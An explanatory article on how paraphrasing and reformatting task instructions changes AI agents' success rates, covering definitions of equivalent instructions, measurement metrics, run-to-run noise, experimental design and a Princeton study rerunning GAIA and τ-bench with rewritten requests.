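# How rewording and reformatting instructions changes the success rates of AI agents

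## What it means to give an agent the same task in different words

An AI agent's wording sensitivity is how much its success at a task depends on the phrasing of the request. A customer who asks a travel clerk for "the cheapest nonstop to Denver" and one who asks for "the lowest fare to Denver without stops" want the same ticket, but an AI agent may succeed at one request and fail at the other. Researchers measure this sensitivity by giving an agent the same task in several wordings and comparing how often it succeeds. The results matter to people who rely on agents and to people who read benchmark scores, since most benchmarks contain only one wording of each task.

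An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading their results. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, passes results back and ends the run. Different tasks can use different scaffolds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a simple scaffold for customer-service tasks that lists the available tools and parses the model's calls to them. For open-ended research questions, it used a loop in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions such as browsing the web or running code. A benchmark is a set of tasks with an automatic checker, and the success rate is the share of task attempts that the checker marks as completed.

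Take a booking agent with tools for searching flights, reading customer profiles, holding a seat and confirming a booking. Its task instruction, the text that tells it what to accomplish, could take any of these forms:

1. Original: "Book Dana Whitfield the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver on 14 March. Pay with the Visa card on her profile."
2. Reworded: "Please get Dana Whitfield a seat on the lowest-priced flight without stops from Boston to Denver on 14 March, and charge the Visa card saved in her profile."
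3. Reordered: "Pay with the Visa card on Dana Whitfield's profile. Book her the cheapest nonstop flight on 14 March from Boston to Denver."
4. As a bulleted list:
   - Book Dana Whitfield the cheapest nonstop flight
   - from Boston to Denver
   - on 14 March
   - Pay with the Visa card on her profile
5. With a harmless detail: the original, followed by "She is going to see her sister."

In a typical run, the model calls the search tool with two cities and a date, and the scaffold returns a list of flights. The model picks the cheapest nonstop one, holds it, finds the Visa card in the profile, pays and confirms. The checker then inspects only the reservation database, not the steps the agent took.

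Versions 2 to 5 are all meaning-preserving changes, because the correct outcome and the information needed to reach it stay the same. Version 2 is a paraphrase, which changes the words or sentence structure. Version 4 is a format change, which changes only the layout. The extra sentence in version 5 is harmless because it doesn't affect which flight is right. Adding "She has a meeting in Denver at noon" would change the task, since a sensible agent might then pass over a cheaper evening flight.

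### When two instructions ask for the same thing

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, gives a compact formal definition. A task has four parts, (*d*, *S*₀, *T*, *v*):

- *d* is the instruction in natural language.
- *S*₀ is the starting state, here the database of flights, customers and bookings before the agent does anything.
- *T* is the set of tools.
- *v* is the checker, a function that takes the starting state and the final state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

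The agent reads *d*, makes a series of tool calls and leaves the world in a final state *S*_f. The run succeeds if *v*(*S*₀, *S*_f) = 1. In Gupta's travel tasks, the checker tests whether the reservation has the status "confirmed" and the expected passenger's name.

Let *G*(*d*) be the set of final states that would correctly fulfil instruction *d*, given the same starting state and tools. Two instructions *d* and *d′* are equivalent when *G*(*d*) = *G*(*d′*), so the same final states should pass the checker for both. The steps an agent takes to reach a final state can differ. One agent may read Dana's profile before it searches and another afterwards, but if both book her the same seat and charge the same card, both have done the task. Gupta borrows the idea from metamorphic testing, a method for testing software whose correct output is hard to state in advance. The tester specifies how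 a known change to the input should affect the output. When an instruction is reworded, the outcome, success or failure, should stay the same.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to customer service for shops and airlines. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the final database exactly matches the one correct database and its replies include the facts the customer needed. The conversation may take any course, because a customer can word the same request in many ways that lead to the same end state.

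The checker *v* does not take the instruction as input, so it stays the same when an experimenter replaces *d* with *d′*. If the rewrite changes what counts as a correct outcome, the agent is graded on a request it never received. Checkers also only approximate *G*(*d*). Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass one of their tasks after returning an item without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids.

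The definition also doesn't cover whether the agent can work out what the instruction refers to. Gupta's list of permitted changes includes replacing a calendar date with "tomorrow". Both refer to the same day, but only an agent that knows today's date can use "tomorrow". A meaning-preserving change therefore has to preserve the necessary information as well as the correct outcome.

### Where a rewrite becomes a different task

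A sixth version, "Grab Dana the cheapest direct flight to Denver on the 14th and put it on her card," sounds like the others. To test whether it gives the same task, we can list the details the original specifies and compare them one by one. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) defines paraphrases of robot instructions this way. The action, object, relation, target and attribute must all stay the same, and a change in any of them makes a new task.

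The sixth version fails as a rewording in four ways. It omits the departure city and the month. "Her card" no longer identifies one card if the profile holds a Visa and a Mastercard. It also replaces "nonstop" with "direct", which in airline usage means that the flight keeps one flight number but may land on the way. An agent that books a cheaper direct flight with a stop in Chicago and charges the Mastercard has done what the request says, but the checker will record a failure. Counting that failure as an effect of wording blames the agent for the rewriter's mistake.

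Benchmark builders are familiar with mistakes like the one about the card. Yao and colleagues found that if an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer could answer differently from run to run, leading to a different final database. So they tested each instruction with an agent, read the transcript and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity left. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. A careless paraphrase can reintroduce the ambiguity they removed.

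Whether two wordings are equivalent also depends on the starting state. If every direct flight in the database is also nonstop, swapping "direct" for "nonstop" doesn't change the task. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as equivalent requests. They are equivalent at most companies, but not at a phone company where the customer has both a phone plan and a subscription to a streaming add-on. Some rewrites only make an instruction less clear. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that a check of household instructions found a "fork" that had become a "tine".

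In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) alter an agent's inputs by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or replacing correct information with something false. Only adding irrelevant information can preserve the task's meaning in the sense used here. In one corporate-acquisition task, they deleted a valuation figure from the agent's working notes. The correct answer was still 5,871.6 million dollars, but the agent could reach it only by asking a simulated user for the missing number. This tests whether an agent notices a gap and asks about it, which is a different skill from understanding a paraphrase.

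On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across realistic software applications, Xu and colleagues found that removing information from the user's request lowered scores far more than any of the other eleven combinations of input and alteration they tried. If a few of a study's paraphrases leave out information, the study could therefore report a large effect of wording that is mostly due to the missing facts.

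### Why researchers expected agents to be sensitive

Researchers had good reason to suspect agents of being touchy about wording, because the language models inside them were touchy about much less. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the wording alone and changed only the layout. They used few-shot prompts, in which one or more solved examples precede the question that the model has to answer. Each example sits in a template such as "Passage: … Answer: …". The authors wrote a small grammar of the parts that could vary:

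- the separator after a label, such as a colon, a dash or a line break
- the spacing between fields
- the casing of the labels, as in "Passage" or "PASSAGE"
- the numbering of list items, as in "(A)", "[A]" or "I."

The solved examples and their order stayed fixed, and the instruction changed only in its references to renumbered options. The changes introduced no synonyms, so the meaning stayed the same.

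For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew ten formats at random from the grammar and measured the model's accuracy under each. They then calculated the spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they highlight is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In a separate test of single edits, on a task about recognising stereotypes, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

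The effect persisted in larger models and in models with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Testing only ten formats can only understate the full range, so for the models that cost most to run, the researchers drew 320 formats. They used half of a fixed number of test questions to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, directing questions in each search towards the formats that seemed most promising. The median spread under this search was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, but the two models were scored by different methods, so these figures are not directly comparable.

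A spread is the distance between the best and worst formats, and a format picked at random will usually land between them. Across 500 formats per task, the median standard deviation was about 4 points, which is large enough to matter but far smaller than the 76-point spread. Which format did better also depended largely on the model. If one format beat another with one model, it did so with a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

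The spread also depended on how answers were scored. Most of the results come from ranking the permitted answers by the probability the model gave each. When the model had to write out its answer instead, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. This seems to be partly because some formats led the model to write something that was not a permitted answer.

Some evidence also hinted that the problem might shrink as models improved. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) found across six models of that period that the prompts whose answers changed most easily also tended to give the lowest accuracy. However, their altered inputs were not strict paraphrases, so a change of answer may sometimes have been correct.

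*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their answers when questions are reworded. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six standard multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered every version. The answer options kept their wording and order. The study always used the model's most probable answer, which rules out variation from random sampling. On average, models gave at least two different answers across the six versions for 15 to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

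Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about level and one improved. The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Why scores fell is less clear. The models may handle unfamiliar phrasing poorly, or their training data may have included the original questions, which would have raised their scores on those. Lunardi and colleagues saw a larger share of falling scores on older benchmarks, which would fit memorisation, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. The paraphrases may also have been faulty. The researchers judged them from patterns in the models' answers and left manual checking to later work. Their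 prompt also told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward for questions of the form "which of these is not…".

### Why agents could do worse, or better

A multiple-choice question ends with one answer, but an agent bases every later step on its first interpretation of the instruction. If it searches for flights on the wrong date, it gets a list of wrong flights, and doing the remaining steps correctly doesn't help. Small drops in accuracy per step also compound over long tasks. If a booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of its tasks. If an awkward phrasing lowered that accuracy to 98% per step, the agent would complete 67%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one.

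Some evidence suggests that agents carry errors forward. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after its inputs were altered, though it had succeeded with the original inputs. The agent rarely questioned the altered input and often passed the bad information along without verifying it. These were selected failures of one model, and many of the alterations removed or falsified facts, so the audit shows how an error spreads but provides little evidence of how often a paraphrase causes one.

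An agent can also understand a paraphrase and still fail, because tools accept only calls in a set format. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) tested eight small open models on sorting news items into four categories and returning the result as JSON, a text format that software can read. It compared a base prompt with three paraphrases that kept every requirement. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, 95% of outputs contained readable JSON under the base prompt but only 15% did under one of the paraphrases, although the chosen category mostly stayed the same. Five of the eight models remained largely stable across the prompts. The study did not repair malformed outputs, whereas a scaffold can reject a malformed call and let the model try again, so an agent's success rate might fall less than these figures suggest.

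That possibility of a second try is the main argument on the other side. Unlike a model answering a quiz question, which has only the question, the booking agent can open Dana's profile to see which cards she has, read the number of stops in the search results, or ask the customer what she meant. In the airline and shop tasks of Yao and colleagues, trying to pay with a card that is not on the profile returns an error, and the agent can correct itself. When Gupta deliberately caused timeouts and similar tool failures, one type of agent recovered from 38 of 47.

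Recovery of that kind may not extend to misread instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their 15 models coped well with failing tools and changes to tool formats, but the models differed widely in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. They call this counterintuitive. It is probably because a failed tool call produces an error message and a misreading usually does not. An agent that searches for flights on the wrong day, for example, gets back an ordinary list of flights. Xu and colleagues saw something similar with tools. Rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, which they attribute to the lack of an error to alert the agent.

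## How the effect of wording is measured and separated from chance

Suppose a researcher gives the booking agent 100 tasks, each once in its original wording and once as a paraphrase. The agent solves 70 under the originals and 70 under the paraphrases, but they are not the same 70:

| | Succeeds on paraphrase | Fails on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on original | 58 | 12 |
| Fails on original | 12 | 18 |

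If rewording an agent's instructions turns twelve successes into failures and twelve failures into successes, its average success rate stays the same even though 24 tasks changed outcome. Whether the agent counts as sensitive to wording depends on the measure, and on how many of those outcomes would have changed if the agent had been rerun with the original wording.

### What each measure counts and what it hides

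The simplest measure is the change in success rate. If *s*₀ is the success rate on the original instructions and *s*₁ the rate on the paraphrases, the change is *s*₁ − *s*₀ in percentage points, or (*s*₁ − *s*₀) / *s*₀ as a fraction of the original rate. Falls from 80% to 60% and from 20% to 15% are both relative drops of 25%, but the first is 20 points and the second only 5. An agent that solves few tasks can drop by only a few points, so the absolute figure can make a weak agent look robust. For the agent in the table, both figures are zero because the gains cancel the losses.

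Rabanser and colleagues turn the relative change into a prompt robustness ratio:

*R* = min(*s*₁ / *s*₀, 1)

One study runs each task five times in its original wording and also tests five paraphrases of it. The score is the agent's success rate on the paraphrases divided by its rate on the original wording, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% gets 0.75. The agent in the table gets 1.0 despite its 24 flips. The cap also hides improvements, because an agent that does better on the paraphrases gets the same 1.0 as one whose success rate doesn't change.

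The cap also biases the ratio downward when the data are noisy. If wording makes no difference, chance will put *s*₁ above *s*₀ about as often as below it. The cap lowers the ratio to 1 when *s*₁ is higher but leaves it unchanged when *s*₁ is lower, so the ratio averages less than 1. With 100 tasks, one run per wording and a 70% chance of success on every task, it averages about 0.96 even when wording has no effect.

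The inconsistency rate compares answers instead of scores. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, define it as

*IR* = (number of tasks where *a*′ ≠ *a*) / (number of tasks)

where *a* is the agent's final answer to the original question and *a*′ its answer to the changed one. Neither has to be correct. If each task in the table has a single right answer, all 24 flips count, because a success and a failure can't share an answer. Some of the 18 tasks that failed both times may count as well, since the agent could have given two different wrong answers. But the rate ignores direction: correcting an answer and ruining one add the same amount. An agent that always gives the same wrong answer has a perfect rate of zero.

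When a study tries more than two wordings, it can report the spread between the best and worst success rates, as Sclar and colleagues did for prompt formats. Adding wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, and chance widens it too. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best and worst of ten such runs will be about 14 points apart on average, so a study that ran ten wordings once each could report a 14-point spread even if wording had no effect on the agent.

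The last measure, pass^k, is about repetition. Yao and colleagues define it as the chance that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^1 is 0.8 and pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62. Its optimistic counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds, estimated as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

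An agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistently it solves each task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% of them all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. It must therefore be close to certain to succeed on roughly half the tasks and much less reliable on the rest.

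A low pass^k shows that an agent is unreliable but not why. In the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, the simulated customer words its messages differently in every run. A failure may come from the customer's phrasing or from chance in the agent's own choices, and pass^k doesn't separate the two. This suited Yao and colleagues, who wanted to test whether an agent copes with varied conversations that have the same meaning. To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher has to keep the text fixed in some runs and change it in others.

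### How often identical runs disagree

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with exactly the same instruction. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. Two runs then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), because either run can be the one that fails, and each case has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The probability of disagreement is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, 42% at *p* = 0.7, and highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 50%.

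If every task in the example has *p* = 0.7, repeating the original instructions would flip about 42 of the 100, so the 24 flips would be fewer than expected from chance alone. If instead the agent always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30, repeating the original instructions would flip none, and all 24 flips would be due to wording. Both agents score 70%, so a researcher can't work out from the score how many flips to expect by chance.

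Real agents fall somewhere in between. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, over 32 test cases. Fifteen cases passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task and the results averaged. If *p̄* is the average success probability and τ² is the variance of *p* from task to task, the expected share of flips between two identical runs is

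2[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − τ²]

For a given average pass rate, chance produces fewer flips when the agent's success probability varies more across tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates this variation, τ², from run-to-run noise because a mean pass rate doesn't reveal it. Suppose the booking agent always solves 50 of its tasks, never solves 10 and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average is again 70%, and rerunning the original instructions should flip 20 tasks on average. The 24 flips are four more than that, a difference that could easily be luck.

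Some published figures already contain the information needed for this control. Rabanser and colleagues report an outcome consistency score, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals 1 minus twice the rerun disagreement, so a score of 0.6 means that two identical runs have different outcomes on 20% of tasks. Because they estimate *p* from only five runs, the calculated disagreement is too low by a fifth on average, and 25% is a better estimate.

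In an experiment with web-browsing agents, *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that rerunning the same condition changed the outcome of 12.1 to 14.3% of tasks, while the average success rate moved by only 0.89 to 2.23 percentage points. If paraphrasing these agents' instructions changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, that would therefore not be evidence that the wording had an effect.

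Paraphrasing only the tasks an agent has already solved makes rewording look more harmful than it is, because some of those first successes were lucky. If the agent has the same probability *p* = 0.7 of solving each of 100 tasks on every run, it solves about 70 on the first run and about 49 of those 70 when they are repeated with the same wording. Its success rate on the selected tasks drops from 100% to 70% by chance alone. A fair comparison uses all the tasks, or selects tasks from one set of runs and measures the original wording again on new runs.

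### How far scores move when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of this noise in coding agents, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent resolves a reported issue in a real software project and automated tests check its work. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, for 12 configurations. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of a run.

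Scores varied across the ten runs of every configuration. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token and so give identical output, the standard deviation still ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three of the six configurations. The software that runs large models rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, and these differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

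A standard deviation of only 1.5 points on 500 tasks, the median in the study, implies that two identical runs disagree on roughly 22% of the tasks, if outcomes on different tasks are independent. (The variance of the score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by 500, where *p* is the probability of success on a task, so the disagreement is 2 × 500 × 0.015².) A researcher who compared one run on the originals with one run on paraphrases would find more than 100 tasks with different outcomes even if the wording had no effect.

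In one of their cases, two runs at temperature 0 had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists split across pages. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run planned to "search for" the relevant class, while the other planned to "check" the source code. The first looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. This small difference in phrasing arose by chance inside the model, but it had the kind of effect that researchers look for when they rephrase an instruction. If an outcome changes after a paraphrase, that change alone can't show whether the paraphrase or chance caused it.

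Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a difference. If two conditions truly differ by Δ points and each has a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs of each is

*n* ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed, this gives:

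| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bjarnason and colleagues intended the formula for comparing agents, but it works equally well for comparing two wordings. To detect a paraphrase that lowers an agent's success rate by 2 percentage points, a researcher would typically need nine runs of the original and nine of the paraphrase, each over all 500 tasks, for a total of 9,000 attempts. With 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be √5 times as large, so the researcher would need about 45 runs of each wording, again 9,000 attempts in total. Detecting a 10-point drop would take far fewer runs.

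*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) measured how much identical runs vary on a single task, in which coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. Each result was scored by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The study's 584 runs included 52 for each of six pairings of an agent with a model. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing favoured the weaker one 28 to 44% of the time, and telling apart the agents compared would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The results show that the problem of variation between identical runs extends beyond pass-or-fail benchmarks, although the study isn't a strict replication of the KTH study, which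 used 500 tasks and a pass mark instead of one task and a continuous score.

The size of the noise varies widely between benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 identical runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this variation comes from the grading, because a language model judges the results and writes new grading points each time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, reran two models three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, with no change in their ranking. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the difference from LiveMCPBench is large. Researchers studying wording therefore need to measure the noise on the benchmark they use.

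### A design that isolates wording

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher writes several paraphrases of each task in a set, then runs the original and every paraphrase several times with the same model, scaffold, tools, starting state and checker. Mixing the runs in time also helps, since the company hosting a model may change it or be under heavier load on some days. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a study of shopping advice from models with web search, took this precaution for its baseline by repeating 50 unchanged prompts 30 times on each of four model configurations within one day, alternating between configurations.

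For each task, the researcher then subtracts the success rate under the original wording from the success rate under the paraphrases, and averages these differences across tasks. Comparing each task with itself removes the effect of some tasks being hard in any wording. The researcher calculates the margin of error from how much the differences vary from task to task.

A fall in the average success rate can be detected without repeated runs. Rerunning an unchanged instruction turns successes into failures as often as the reverse, so a clear imbalance suggests that the wording had an effect, even if each version ran only once. If 18 successes had become failures in the example and only 6 failures had become successes, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 2% of the time. The 12–12 split offers no such evidence. Wording may have no effect on the agent, or it may help on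 some tasks and hurt on others, and only repeated runs can distinguish these possibilities.

Separating the effect of wording from chance requires repeated runs of both the original instruction and the paraphrase. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success on a task under the original and *q* its chance under the paraphrase. One run of each will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the original will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two of the paraphrase with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these last two probabilities from the first gives (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when the paraphrase has no effect on the agent's chance of success and positive when it raises or lowers it.

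Subtracting only the original's rerun rate can mislead. If a paraphrase raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9, the original and paraphrase disagree 34% of the time, while two runs of the original disagree 42% of the time. Subtracting 42% would make the wording effect negative. Two runs of the paraphrase disagree 18% of the time, so the average of the two rerun rates is 30%, and subtracting that average leaves an excess of 4 percentage points. The excess is the square of the change in the chance of success, so 0.04 corresponds to a change of 0.2. A substantial wording effect can therefore produce only a small excess of disagreement, which takes many runs to distinguish from chance.

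Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models at temperature 0 on a simpler problem: 150 requests that each required calling the right functions with the right arguments. They ran the original requests ten times and each of four lightly altered versions five times. One version removed extra spaces, one put neutral labels around the request, and two added a generic sentence about tools, either before or after it. No model's average accuracy differed by more than about 2 points between versions.

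In Chen and colleagues' experiments, outcomes on single tasks varied roughly one to four times as much with wording as they did between reruns, based on the rerun figures in their appendix. They report a ratio of 11 to 58, which is misleading because it divides the standard deviation of outcomes on single tasks, for wording, by the standard deviation of whole scores, for reruns. Averaging over 150 independent tasks shrinks a standard deviation about twelvefold by itself.

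The same numbers can be converted into the share of tasks that flipped between success and failure. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 3.4% of tasks flipped between a typical pair of altered versions, compared with 1.2% between reruns. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were about 2.7% and 0.1%, and for Llama 3.3 70B, both were about 1%. Wording seems to have had an effect beyond rerun variation on the first two models and no visible effect on the third. All the rates are low, as one would expect for tasks without a long series of steps in which a small difference could grow.

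With more than two wordings, researchers can use the same logic to divide the total variance. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in right and wrong answers into three parts: stable differences in difficulty between tasks, differences between wordings of the same task, and differences between runs of the same wording. Running each wording only once doesn't separate the second part from the third, so *Brittlebench* treats its figure for wording as an upper bound. The same caution applies to Zhang and Guo's inconsistency rates, because they ran each original question once per configuration.

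Studies in neighbouring fields have used the fuller design. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems under two prompts and ran every combination five times, for 15,840 runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) applied a rerun control to a language model that judges which of two answers is better. Rerunning its default instructions reversed 2.0% of the verdicts. Seven other sets of instructions changed more verdicts than that, both where the default verdict was clear and where it was close, though the difference from the rerun was smallest for the closest verdicts. Of 496 prompts, 162 kept the same outcome under all eight sets of instructions when the comparison used one run of each. Only 131 did when it used every run, so the other 31 had seemed stable only because each set of instructions was represented by a single run.

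Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can make the result for a given set of tasks as precise as one likes, but don't show how an agent would perform on tasks outside the set. Similarly, a hundred runs of one paraphrase measure its effect very well but leave the effect of the next paraphrase unknown. The best way to divide a limited number of runs between wordings and repeats depends on whether results vary more between wordings or between repeats of the same wording.

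## Agent benchmarks rerun with rewritten requests

The most direct way to measure how much wording matters in practice is to take an existing benchmark, rewrite every request the way ordinary users might have typed it, and run the agents again. If an agent solves 70% of the tasks as written and 60% as rewritten, its users can expect a success rate about ten points below the original score. The method's weakness is that a realistic rewrite changes many things at once. One sentence may gain a synonym, a typo and a new word order, and the success rate alone can't show which change lowered it.

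Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran such a test on 15 models as part of a wider study of agent reliability, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

### How the Princeton team rewrote its tasks

The tasks come from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The study used 165 GAIA questions, which people find conceptually simple but which take an agent several steps of web browsing, calculation or file reading. The agent's short answer must match the correct one exactly, apart from some differences in formatting. The other tasks are airline requests from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark of Yao and colleagues. The Princeton team kept 26 of the 50 requests because Cuadron and colleagues had reported errors in the other 24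 in 2025. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline set lists the kinds of error: wrong answer keys, answer keys that break the airline's policy, ambiguous requests, and requests about dates that have already passed.

Leaving out the ambiguous requests makes sense in a test of wording, since a paraphrase can lead an agent to read such a request in a way the checker doesn't accept. But it seems to have made little difference overall. Success rates clearly rose on the 26 clean tasks, but the agents' robustness scores did not reliably improve.

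GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task, and the team stored them for reuse. The protocol defines four strengths of rewriting:

- Mild: synonyms, a more or less formal tone, a switch between active and passive voice, and small changes of structure
- Medium: information in a new order, restructured sentences, a shift of perspective and a mix of styles
- Strong: a complete conversational rewrite, which may adopt a persona or leave some information implicit
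- Naturalistic: the habits of real typing, such as typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments, erratic capitals and casual punctuation

The main results come from the naturalistic versions, so they don't show how the loss grows from mild to strong rewriting. They also cover more than strict paraphrase, since the instructions to GPT-4o for this level suggest self-corrections ("I mean..."), hedges ("I think"), typos and shorthand.

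The study prints a few samples. One original request is for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A naturalistic version, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)", has the same meaning. Another begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris". This version already names the country and its capital, so the agent has less to do than with the original.

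In one airline sample at the strong level, the original passenger wants to fly from New York to Seattle with three checked bags. In one rewrite, she says she is "not a morning person" and will have "a few bags with me", three in total. The rewrite omits the word "checked", so an agent could reasonably take the bags for hand luggage. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the original information, but the protocol's automatic filter removed only rewrites shorter than ten characters. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from rewrites that made a task easier or harder.

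On the airline tasks, the team rewrote the opening request and told the simulated customer to keep up the new style for the rest of the conversation. At the strong level, for example, the customer was told to use contractions and fillers such as "um" and "basically". This is realistic, since a person who types carelessly once will probably do so again, but it is a larger change than rewording one instruction. The simulated customer's phrasing also varies between runs of the original task, so the baseline isn't fixed.

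On GAIA, the study includes some rewording in a separate test of changes to the agent's environment, meaning the format of data and tools. For the airline tasks, this test changes only the tools, for example by renaming the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or rewriting a departure time of 14:00 as 2:00 PM. For GAIA, it also changes the question. In the study's example, a question about the population of Paris on 2024-01-15 becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The test also includes changes to the style of an instruction and the order of its bullet points. A high environment score on GAIA is therefore partly evidence that models tolerate reformatted instructions, and the study's prompt robustness score leaves those changes out.

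### Losses under paraphrase, tool faults and format changes

Rabanser and colleagues score their tests of paraphrases, tool faults and environment changes with the same capped ratio. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, averages these scores over the two benchmarks for each of the 15 models:

| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest | Models at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
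| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Environment changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0 |

The typical model loses about an eighth of its successes when the requests read like casual typing, and every model loses some. The team calls prompt robustness a key differentiator between models because scores in the other two tests cluster near the maximum. The table only partly supports this, since the gap between the lowest and highest scores is about the same in all three tests. But a few models account for nearly all of that gap under tool faults, while scores under paraphrases are spread across the whole range. The agent that ranks first for overall reliability scores 0.84 under paraphrases, below the median.

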